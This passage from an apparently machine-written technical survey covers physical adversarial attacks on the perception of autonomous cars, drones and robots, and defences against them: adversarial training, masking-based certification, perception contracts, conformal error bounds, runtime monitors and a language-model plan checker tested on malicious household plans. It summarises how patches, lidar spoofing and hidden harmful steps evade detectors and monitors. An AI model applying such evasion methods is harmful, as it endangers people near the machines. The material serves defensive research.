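Other incidents that look like attacks did not exploit the cars' reliance on cameras. In August 2023, a Cruise car drove into wet concrete at a San Francisco construction site, but nobody had put the concrete there to trap it. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network for the cluster of robotaxis that stopped in North Beach that month. Vandals have also smashed robotaxis and set them on fire, but they could do the same to cars without cameras.

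In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that wooden decoys of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Drones spotted the decoys, but people chose the targets from the pictures, so this is evidence about human judgement rather than computer vision. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. That makes the tyres the closest known wartime equivalent of an adversarial patch, though her remark doesn't establish that they ever saved an aircraft.

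False positioning signals have the longest record. In 2019, C4ADS, a research group in Washington, counted 9,883 suspected cases affecting 1,311 civilian ships in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria. Both sides in Ukraine jam or falsify satellite signals to throw drones and missiles off course. In 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show in Hong Kong, and the organisers blamed deliberate jamming. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a civilian drone hijacked with false GPS signals, but it gives no place or date, so the case is hard to verify. In 2012, a University of Texas team steered a small helicopter drone this way in a well-documented research experiment. All these attacks targeted satellite receivers rather than cameras.

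Nobody in these cases appears to have computed a pattern to fool a particular model. NIST's account of real-world attacks on machine vision includes no robots or vehicles, but it also suggests that attackers mostly use other methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. ATLAS labels altering an input by hand "Realized", but computing the alteration with full access to the model only "Demonstrated".

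The record of real attacks is surely incomplete, because an altered scene leaves little trace in a machine's logs. But if real attackers prefer objects like cones and tyres, most of their attacks fall under the plausible-scene definition, for which nobody has a general proof method.

### The attacker has to be there

People who don't worry much about these attacks usually argue that someone has to be physically present, might be seen or caught, and can typically reach only one machine at a time.

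Attackers can put up a sign and leave, which removes some of their risk. If the sign stands for three days on a route that 40 drones a day use, a single visit reaches 120 flights. But other people can find the sign too. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks often need setting up in advance, and that an altered traffic sign is unlikely to escape notice for long. Even 120 flights is a small number compared with how many chatbots might read a popular web page in an hour.

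Machines in a fleet often share a model. MITRE warns that someone can verify an attack on an offline copy and then use it against many devices that run the same model. This makes the attack easier to prepare, but if it relies on physical signs, someone still has to put up each one. It spreads widely only if other people copy it. Breier and Hou treat hardware weaknesses that carry over between vehicles as a separate reason for concern, and they want test results instead of documents when the harm could be major. The same rule would make sense for a vision model shared by a fleet.

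Radio attacks are an exception to the limit of one machine at a time, because a single transmitter can mislead every receiver within range. This is how so many ships came to report false positions. A camera attack only affects cameras that have the object in view.

Some attackers already control the place where they want to put a sign, such as a neighbour with a garden, a shopkeeper with a window or an air force with a runway. The air force also has no reason to fear the police. Owners have all the time they need to adjust a sign until it works, and an odd picture on a private roof looks less suspicious than a stranger with a ladder. But investigators will know whom to question about a sign on someone's roof, so an owner who wants to steal a parcel takes a much greater risk than one who only wants drones to stay away.

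Having to be physically present limits the number of attempts. An attack on a whole fleet of delivery drones is therefore much less likely to use signs than a stolen account. But this requirement doesn't lower the chance that a given attempt succeeds, or the harm if it does, and it protects a machine least where someone has a particular reason to target that machine or that place. The protection also depends on attackers wanting to go unnoticed. Safe Street Rebel filmed its members putting cones on driverless cars and posted the videos online because it wanted as many people as possible to see them and do the same.

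## Defences that check or harden perception

A company that flies delivery drones can't stop strangers from putting boards, patches or bright lights where its cameras will see them. It can try to make the perception model harder to fool, or check the model's output before the drone acts on it. But most defence research deals with later steps in the control loop. Of the 61 defence records that Liu and colleagues counted, 46 cover the commands a model sends to the machine and only 20 cover perception. By comparison, half of the attack records cover perception.

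Liu and colleagues think engineers prefer a last barrier just before the motors because they can't fully trust the model. Such a barrier can stop a drone from flying into a wall it has detected. But if the barrier relies on a perception model that someone has fooled, it may allow a landing on an occupied lawn. Liu and colleagues also warn that relying only on late checks can cause more false stops.

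### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked pictures. Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that make the loss L small on clean pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst change δ within a set limit:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

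The part that starts with "max" is an attack. The training program runs a new attack for every batch of pictures, so training takes several times as long. The finished model runs at its normal speed, an advantage over most of the other defences.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), reports the classic measurement, which used small pictures in ten classes and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The trained network made well over twice as many mistakes on clean pictures and still mislabelled more than half of the attacked ones. Later methods have improved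 both figures.

The protection from adversarial training may not carry over to other kinds of attack. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) points out that the defender must know the type and size of the attacker's change in advance. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2020) found that training against faint noise gave very limited protection against physical attacks such as stickers on a stop sign. A maker could train on stickers too, but an attacker could then switch to another kind of attack, such as light from a lamp.

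Standard accuracy tests can also miss some of the method's side effects. A test that didn't include a request for the red mug, for example, wouldn't have revealed that the robot model in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* had learned to ignore colour. Some robot makers can't use the method because they rent a closed model over the internet and have no access to its weights.

### Checks against time and physics

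A patch may change the label a detector gives an object without changing how the object moves. If a patch makes a detector label a car as a person, the "person" is still wide and low, and travels at 50 km/h. Man, Muller and colleagues describe PercepGuard in *That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), which compares an object's label with its size and movement over several frames. They report that PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks by people who knew about the check, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

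A 5% false alarm rate is high for a car in traffic. If a car tracks 300 ordinary objects in an hour, it would raise 15 false alarms, and it may go for years without meeting a real attack. It can't brake hard for every alarm, but it could slow down or rely more on another sensor.

Comparing frames doesn't help with an object that the detector never finds, because there is no movement to examine. It also won't catch a false object that behaves like a real one, such as a forged stop sign that stays in place.

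Other defences check whether lidar data is physically possible. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so a lidar shouldn't record points behind it. When an attacker uses a laser to add a false car, the lidar often still records points behind the false car. Sun, Cao and colleagues used this difference in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) to reduce the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. Their check detects impossible objects, so it doesn't help when an attacker makes a real one disappear.

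### When a second sensor is independent evidence

Most earlier lidar attacks took place under controlled conditions, so it was unclear whether anyone could attack a moving car. Sato and colleagues tested this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2025). Their system tracked an approaching car and interfered with its lidar from up to 110 metres away. With the car at 60 km/h, they report that the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in hiding an object until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance. The attack also worked against newer lidars that mark their pulses to recognise their own echoes.

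That attack leaves the camera alone, so a car with both sensors might still detect the obstacle, but one object can fool both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues computed the shape of a solid object so that neither sensor's software would detect it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the open-source driving systems they tested, and in simulation a car running one of those systems hit the object every time. They also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar. The driving software is now old, but the result shows that different sensors don't always provide independent evidence.

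Two sensors are independent if fooling one doesn't make an attacker more likely to fool the other. If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of two independent sensors, the chance of fooling the car depends on what it does when the sensors disagree.

| Rule | Attacker hides a real obstacle | Attacker creates a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
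| Brake only if both sensors report it | 19% | 1% |

To hide an obstacle under the first rule, the attacker has to fool both sensors (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), but fooling either one is enough to create a false obstacle (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%). So the designer has to choose which attack to make easier. If a single object always fools both sensors or neither, both attacks succeed 10% of the time under either rule, and the second sensor adds no protection against them.

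Two cameras side by side are a poor check against a patch, since both photograph it. A depth estimate computed from the camera image isn't a second sensor, because it depends on the same image. Liu and colleagues warn of a similar problem when language models do the checking: a planner and its "independent" judge may make the same mistake if they use the same model or the same corrupted description of the scene. In the OpenPilot simulations, an emergency brake was likewise far more effective when it used its own sensor than when it used the false distance.

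A separate sensor can also lose its value when one network combines all the readings. If that network has learned to rely mostly on the camera, a correct lidar reading may have little effect. Li and colleagues list the fragility of this kind of combined perception among the problems researchers have overlooked.

### How double masking certifies a picture

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Xiang and colleagues' double masking method covers parts of the picture and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It works with any image classifier. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and puts any pattern anywhere in the picture, as long as the pattern fits within one patch of limited size.

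Suppose the picture is 224 pixels on each side and the patch is at most 32 pixels on each side, which is 2% of the picture's area. The defender places a blank mask of 64 by 64 pixels in six positions across and six down, 36 in all. The positions across start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so it fits under the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. The positions down have the same spacing, so at least one of the 36 masks always covers the whole patch.

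The program then follows three steps:

1. It makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask, and asks the classifier to label them. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If the copy's label never changes, the program returns that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, the program returns the most common label from step 1.

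If a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier label it a speed limit sign, thirty-five masked copies might get the label "speed limit", while the one whose mask covers the patch gets "stop". A majority vote would give the wrong answer. But the mask hides the patch in the "stop" copy, so adding more masks shouldn't change its label, and step 2 returns "stop".

To certify the defence on a picture, the defender takes a clean version whose correct label is known and runs the classifier on it with each of the 36 masks alone and each of the 630 pairs of masks. If the classifier labels all 666 masked pictures correctly, no patch within the limit can make the program return a wrong label.

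The proof rules out a wrong answer at each step. Step 1 can't return one, because the copy whose mask covers the patch is identical to a masked clean picture, which the classifier labels correctly. Step 2 could return a wrong label only if the classifier gave that label under all 36 second masks, but one of those masks covers the patch, which again leaves a masked clean picture that the classifier labels correctly. The program could reach step 3 with a wrong majority only if the correct label was in the minority in step 1. In that case, the copy with the patch covered would have passed step 2, and the program would already have returned the correct label.

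### Certified accuracy since 2021

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the proof works. The next table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against one square patch covering 2% of the picture.

Xiang and colleagues' 2021 result more than doubled the previous best of 26.0%. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets a designer trade certified accuracy for speed. Its figures here come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares PatchCURE with the paper's own method. The highest figure is from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

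| Method | Clean pictures labelled correctly | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The CertMask figure needs caution because the method's guarantee seems to have a gap. CertMask uses one round of masks, placed so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the labels disagree, it looks for a label that appears exactly six times, and otherwise returns the most common one. If the correct label appears seven times and a wrong one appears in all the other copies, it returns the wrong one. Xiang and colleagues gave PatchCleanser a second round because an attacker can manipulate the labels of all the copies in which the patch is still visible. A single round isn't necessarily faster either, since Lyu and colleagues' setting for a 2% patch requires 1,176 masked copies under their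 formula. Without CertMask's result, PatchCleanser's figure from 2021 is still the highest in the table.

PatchCleanser took about 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. With fewer, larger masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. According to *PatchCURE*, strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, although PatchCURE's fastest version runs at about the same speed as one.

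Certified accuracy also depends on how well the classifier works on masked pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to pictures of traffic signs and certified only 1.7% of them with one network and 4.8% with another. After training that accounted for the masks, these figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

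PatchCleanser's certificates apply only to pictures whose correct labels are already known. A company can learn that 62.1% of its test pictures are safe from these patches, but not whether the frame its drone has just recorded is safe. MRCert is meant to solve this by checking combinations of up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture once a patch has changed the classifier's answer. MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 24.8% of the ImageNet pictures they had attacked with a 2% patch, while PatchCURE certified none.

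Certifying that a defence will detect a patch is easier than certifying that it will recover the right label. Minority Reports, an older masking method that only raises an alarm, reached 74.3% in Xiang and colleagues' tests. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends detection guarantees to some images that the classifier gets wrong. But an attacker who wants a robot to stop may set off the alarm deliberately, and a car still needs a way to respond when it has no label to act on.

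### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. A board fills more of the picture as a drone descends towards it, so the defender would have to plan for a much larger patch. PatchCleanser can do this, but its certified accuracy falls to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the picture. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape: on a sample of 500 pictures, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area.

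Several patches are harder still to defend against. In the same sample, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of pictures against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. With two patches, the defender has to check every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 masked pictures instead of the 666 needed for one patch. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 comparison, neither PatchCURE nor a leading method of another type could certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide.

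For a classifier, the proof also covers a small board with false text, because the board counts as a patch. But the method needs a fixed list of labels to check whether the answers agree. A vision-language model writes its plan in sentences, and two good plans may use different words, so agreement is harder to check. Like text masking, this method can also hide text that the robot needs.

Each certificate covers a single picture, but a car or drone acts on many in succession. Successive frames look alike, so even with a certified accuracy of 62.1%, the defence might certify nearly every frame on one approach to a sign and none on another.

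Liu and colleagues call for certificates that cover whole trajectories. One might guarantee that a drone never drifts more than 0.4 metres off target, as in the earlier example of a control loop that halves the error on each pass. The proof would need a limit, in metres, on the error an attacker can add, and evidence that the controller shrinks the error, neither of which is provided by a certificate that the label is still "lawn".

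### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker trying to fool a protected drone will target the whole system, including its defence. Suppose a program looks for brightly coloured patches and covers them. It may stop every patch in a test that uses old, brightly coloured ones. But an attacker who knows about the program can look for a dull pattern that also fools the drone's object detector, so the test is a poor guide to how well the drone would resist that attacker.

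Researchers have made this mistake many times. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making it hard for standard attacks to calculate useful changes to the input. Attacks adapted to those seven defeated six completely and one partially. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more, although most of the original papers had included some adaptive testing.

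The traffic sign study shows how large the difference can be. One of its networks, with mask-aware training and the defence switched on, correctly labelled 80.9% of pictures containing an actual adversarial patch. But the researchers had computed those patches to fool the undefended network. An attacker who took the defence into account might reduce that accuracy, though not below the certified 53.5% if the patch stayed within the limit. Both figures come from 2,000 test pictures with digital patches, so neither measures how a printed patch would perform on a road.

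The same study found that a defence can lower accuracy on attacked pictures. With ordinary training, this network labelled 76.1% of them correctly without PatchCleanser and 72.8% with it, because the masks themselves caused mistakes.

Passing an adaptive test doesn't prove that a defence is secure, since a stronger attack may still defeat it. Researchers also have to measure how the defence affects ordinary tasks, because a robot that refuses every task would have an attack success rate close to zero but be useless. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to report false stops, delays and failures on ordinary tasks alongside the attack success rate.

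### How much delay a control loop can bear

A machine keeps moving while its software checks a picture. The next table shows how far three machines, at example speeds, would travel while PatchCleanser checks one picture on its slow and fast settings.

| Machine | Distance in 79 milliseconds | Distance in 672 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h | 1.1 m | 9.3 m |
| Drone descending at 1 m/s | 8 cm | 67 cm |
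| Robot arm moving at 10 cm/s | 0.8 cm | 6.7 cm |

The acceptable delay depends on how far away the obstacle is when the machine first sees it:

time available = (distance to obstacle − stopping distance) ÷ speed

If a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car that needs 14 metres to stop, the car must start braking within 6 metres. At 13.9 metres per second, it has 0.43 seconds for everything it must do before braking. Only the fast setting would finish in that time. If the camera can see a stop sign from 60 metres away, the car has 3.3 seconds, which is enough for either setting. The settings' running times are from 2021, and newer hardware should reduce them.

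Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies on several processors at once, or checking only some of the frames. A single processor takes 672 milliseconds to check a frame, so it could check only about one in 20 from a camera that records 30 frames per second. Checking some of the frames works if the car can wait for a checked frame before it relies on what it sees. If it acts on unchecked frames, an attacker needs to fool only those.

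Liu and colleagues propose a similar division of work for robots controlled by large models. Simple geometric checks would run on every cycle of the control loop, and a large model would examine the scene less often, with extra checks when something looked unusual. An attacker who knew this would try to keep everything looking normal, so tests would have to include attacks that never trigger the extra checks.

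## Assurance for the whole control loop

A certified patch defence can guarantee the label of one picture, but that doesn't show that a car will stop in time. To show that, an engineer has to reason about the camera model, the controller and the brakes together. If the controller receives the car's true distance and speed, the engineer can prove that the car will brake early enough. In practice, the controller receives estimates from a camera model, and the engineer can't prove that model correct because there is no complete definition of correct seeing.

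Researchers work around this obstacle in four ways. Some assume a limit on the camera model's error and prove that the machine is safe as long as the error stays within it. Some replace the camera with a mathematical model of its pictures or its mistakes. Some estimate the error limit from test runs. Others leave the learned controller unproven and add a simpler one that can override it.

### A braking rule with a condition

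Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a parked van and can brake at 5 m/s². Ignoring any reaction delay, it needs this distance to stop:

10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres

The camera model estimates the distance to the van with an error of at most 2 metres. If the car brakes as soon as the reading falls to 12 metres, the van is still at least 10 metres away, so the car always stops in time. The next table shows what happens with different errors in the reading.

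| Error in the reading | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m too short | 14 m | Stops 4 m from the van |
| None | 12 m | Stops 2 m from the van |
| 2 m too long | 10 m | Stops just as it reaches the van |
| 5 m too long | 7 m | Hits the van at about 5.5 m/s |
| 15 m too long | Never brakes | Hits the van at 10 m/s |

In the last row, the reading is still 15 metres at impact, so it never reaches the braking threshold. An attacker might cause such an error with a patch on the van. The OpenPilot simulations used false distances of 10 to 38 metres, so 15 isn't extreme.

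The engineer proved that the car stops in time if the error is at most 2 metres. The attack pushed the error above 2 metres, so the crash doesn't contradict the proof.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract turns the error limit into a specification for the camera model. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define it by two conditions in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Let x be the true state of the car, e the surrounding conditions (such as fog), h(x, e) the camera model's output and M(x) the set of outputs the contract allows. R is a set of safe states that a well-informed controller can always keep the car inside.

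conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every listed condition e

correctness: for every x in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to a next state that is also in R

For the car approaching the van, M(x) contains every reading within 2 metres of the true distance. An engineer can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of braking. Conformance depends on a neural network and the weather, and researchers usually only check it against data.

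A moving car has no access to the true distance, so it can't check whether a reading satisfies the contract. Miao and colleagues therefore have the car work out all the true states that could have produced the reading and act on the most dangerous one. If a reading of 12 metres could come from a true distance of 10 to 14 metres, the car behaves as if the van were 10 metres away.

They learned these ranges from data and tested the method on simulated cruise control in different weather and on different roads. The original system caused a safety violation in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of these (73%), and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining violations to learned ranges that didn't fully conform to the camera model's behaviour. They couldn't prove that the ranges would conform.

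The proof covers only the listed conditions, and Miao and colleagues rely on experts to choose them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to a landing aircraft and to a drone flying through gates, and its method can find conditions, such as a low sun, that might make the system unsafe. An engineer can then forbid flights when the sun is low, but the list won't include a pattern that an attacker has yet to compute.

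The engineer could write a contract that accounts for the attack. If readings might be up to 15 metres too long, the car would have to brake at a reading of 25 metres. With an accurate camera, it would then stop 15 metres short of every parked van, which would make it useless in a narrow street. Even this contract wouldn't cover a patch that makes the detector miss the van, because there would be no reading to correct.

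### Replacing the camera with a model of it

In closed-loop verification, researchers replace the camera with a mathematical model and calculate every state the machine could reach. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network used pictures from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, and a simple formula turned these estimates into a steering command.

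There are far too many possible pictures to check one by one, so the team trained a second network, called a generator, to draw the runway as it would look from any position and angle. Two extra numbers accounted for other differences, such as how much of a centre-line dash was visible. They then joined the generator to the steering network to make a single network that takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels.

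The team then divided the possible positions and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of steering commands the network could give and all the cells the aircraft could reach next. They worked backwards from the cells off the runway to find which starting points might lead there. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway would stay on it if its initial angle was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of straight, it would be near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge, pointing outwards.

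These guarantees hold only for pictures that the generator can draw. The training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists other simplifications that made the calculation possible, including shrinking colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could match each training picture. That is a sensible test for ordinary runway scenes, but it wouldn't reveal that the generator couldn't draw a strange board someone had put beside the runway.

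A simpler approach is to count the perception model's mistakes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. In tests on 11,108 images, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time, but judged that it was pointing to one side 30.4% of the time and to the other side 2.1%. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of such percentages. A standard program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, taking less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

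This calculation assumes that the pictures the system sees in use come from the same distribution as the test pictures. It also draws each new mistake at random, so it gives a long run of identical mistakes a very low probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by using separate error tables for bright and dark pictures. With a single table, the analysis treats the light as changing at random from one step to the next. An attacker's pattern would need its own table, and only someone who already had the pattern could measure its error rates.

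In the latest work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply these ideas to emergency braking. They checked a simulated car in which one network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel picture and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For colour pictures, they built a new stand-in whose pictures vary with physical quantities, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions.

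| Pictures | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Presumably many of the failures involve a car that starts too close and too fast for any brakes to stop it in time. The team had so far analysed almost none of the undecided colour cells, and estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

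Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their stand-in to a real camera. Their method also works poorly on networks that use attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. In about 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe for a small convolutional network but only 10 for an attention network. The attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately but was much harder to verify. It had 1.73 million parameters, and OpenVLA has about 4,000 times as many.

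### Taking the error limit from test runs

The 2-metre limit in the braking example has to come from somewhere. With conformal prediction, an engineer can calculate it from test runs without knowing how the camera model works. In each run, the engineer compares the camera's readings with the true distances and records the largest error. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rule for choosing a limit. If there are K recorded errors, sorted from smallest to largest, and the next run may exceed the limit with a probability of at most δ, the limit is the error in position p:

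p = ⌈(K + 1) × (1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 test runs and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2 metres, there is at least a 95% chance that the largest error in the next run will be 2 metres or less.

The rule works because, if the next run is the same kind of run as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In at least 95 of those places, the error doesn't exceed the limit.

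Higher confidence requires more runs. For a 99.9% guarantee, 99 runs give p = 100, but there is no hundredth error to use, so the engineer needs at least 999 runs. Setting a separate limit for each moment of a run also increases the number needed, because the allowed failure probability must be divided among the moments, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. For 95% confidence over 100 moments, each moment needs 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 runs. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) avoids this division by treating each run as a single result, as in the braking example, but its method still requires knowing the true state throughout the test runs.

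A single limit for the whole run can be unnecessarily strict, because a camera may be accurate at low speed and blur at high speed. Geng and colleagues calculate different limits for different states and use them to predict where the machine could go. They tested this on a simple simulated car with a camera and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the predicted range of positions was much smaller than with limits that varied only over time.

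All these guarantees require the test runs and the next run to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing what happens in the next run. If a patch adds 15 metres to the reading, the new error will rank last every time, and its size cannot be predicted from 99 runs without a patch.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) confirms that a change in conditions invalidates ordinary conformal prediction, and describes newer methods for data that aren't exchangeable. These methods can widen the limit as conditions get worse, which should help if fog thickens over several minutes, but they are less useful if the first large error comes two seconds before a crash.

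The condition can also fail without an attacker. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) points out that a robot's own control loop can shift the data. If test results lead an engineer to make a car brake earlier, the camera will see the van from different distances than it did in the tests. The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If 5% of runs take place at night, and the camera exceeds the limit on every night run but never by day, the 95% guarantee still holds, even though it doesn't protect anyone driving at night.

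### A monitor with its own range sensor

With runtime assurance, the learned controller drives the car until it is about to leave a set of safe states, and then a trusted monitor takes over. "Safe" has to mean more than "hasn't crashed yet". A car 8 metres from the van at 10 m/s hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The monitor therefore needs a set of states from which the car can always stay safe. Control engineers often describe such a set with a control barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or more for every state in the set. For the car, with distance d and speed v, the formula could be:

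b = d − v² ÷ (2 × 5)

At 30 metres and 10 m/s, b is 20. At 10 metres, it is zero and the car must brake.

Suppose the car has a radar that measures distance to within 0.5 metres, and the monitor reads it 20 times a second. The car travels 0.5 metres between readings, so the monitor has to brake when the radar reading falls to:

10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11 metres

If a patch adds 15 metres to the camera's reading, the learned controller still fails to brake. But the monitor brakes when the van is between 10 and 11.5 metres away, and the car stops in time. The engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the patch or the camera model, and the monitor's code can be short enough to check thoroughly.

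The proof still depends on perception, because it assumes that the radar error is at most 0.5 metres. That assumption is much easier to justify, because a radar measures distance from an echo instead of inferring it from a picture. But an attacker who can falsify the echo breaks this guarantee just as the patch broke the other one, and the monitor doesn't help with objects that return too weak an echo.

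Distance alone also can't show whether the machine is doing the right thing. If a sign tricks a delivery drone into landing in the neighbour's garden, the drone can still descend slowly, avoid every person and tree, and land gently without ever leaving the set of safe states. A monitor could catch some of these mistakes by comparing the landing spot with the address in a signed delivery order.

The monitor also needs a safe action to perform once it takes over, and no single way of stopping is safe for every machine. Feng and colleagues recommend runtime assurance along with hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. They propose measuring how quickly the safeguards respond and how often the robot stays within its limits.

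### Searching simulations for failures

Engineers can also look for failures directly. Scenic is a programming language for describing a range of scenes, such as a car approaching a parked van at any distance between 20 and 80 metres in varying weather. The VerifAI toolkit can generate scenes from such a description, run the system in a simulator and search for scenes in which it fails. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that VerifAI can find counterexamples but can't provide guarantees.

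This kind of search takes little compute and is often effective. In the emergency-braking study, Akinwande and colleagues first tried random starting points and conditions in each cell, which found most of the failures. On the greyscale pictures, every cell where the search found no failures was in fact safe, but the team could only establish this with proofs that took about a thousand GPU-hours. The earlier method had failed to identify one unsafe cell, but it had left that cell undecided rather than calling it safe.

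Finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose a system fails in one scene out of every 10,000. A search of 10,000 random scenes will miss every failure with this probability:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a simulator runs 10,000 random scenes of ordinary driving without a failure, the failure rate for scenes of that kind is probably below about 3 in 10,000. But an attacker doesn't pick scenes at random. A printed grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and an attacker needs only one that works. Testers can search for harmful patterns as attackers do, but they could still miss some, and they can't find failures caused by objects or lighting that the simulator doesn't include.

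### Checking a robot's plan

These proofs are all hard to apply to robots controlled by large models. If a vision-language model (VLM) writes a plan in ordinary language, an engineer can't easily define what makes the plan safe as a limit in metres. A common alternative is to have another model check the plan before the robot carries it out.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), the plan checker that checks for medicine in a discarded box, starts with a list of the objects in a home and removes those that the plan doesn't involve. A language model then checks the plan one action at a time. After each action it accepts, another request to the model updates a record of each object's location and state. If the model classifies an action as malicious, the robot stops.

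To test PROTEA, the team took 750 harmless household plans from a simulator and created malicious versions by inserting harmful behaviour. Some attacks were obvious, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. Others had five or more innocent steps between the harmful ones. The team compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the same model read the whole plan at once. In the next table, "caught" is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were malicious.

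| Judge | Caught, whole plan | Correct alarms, whole plan | Caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
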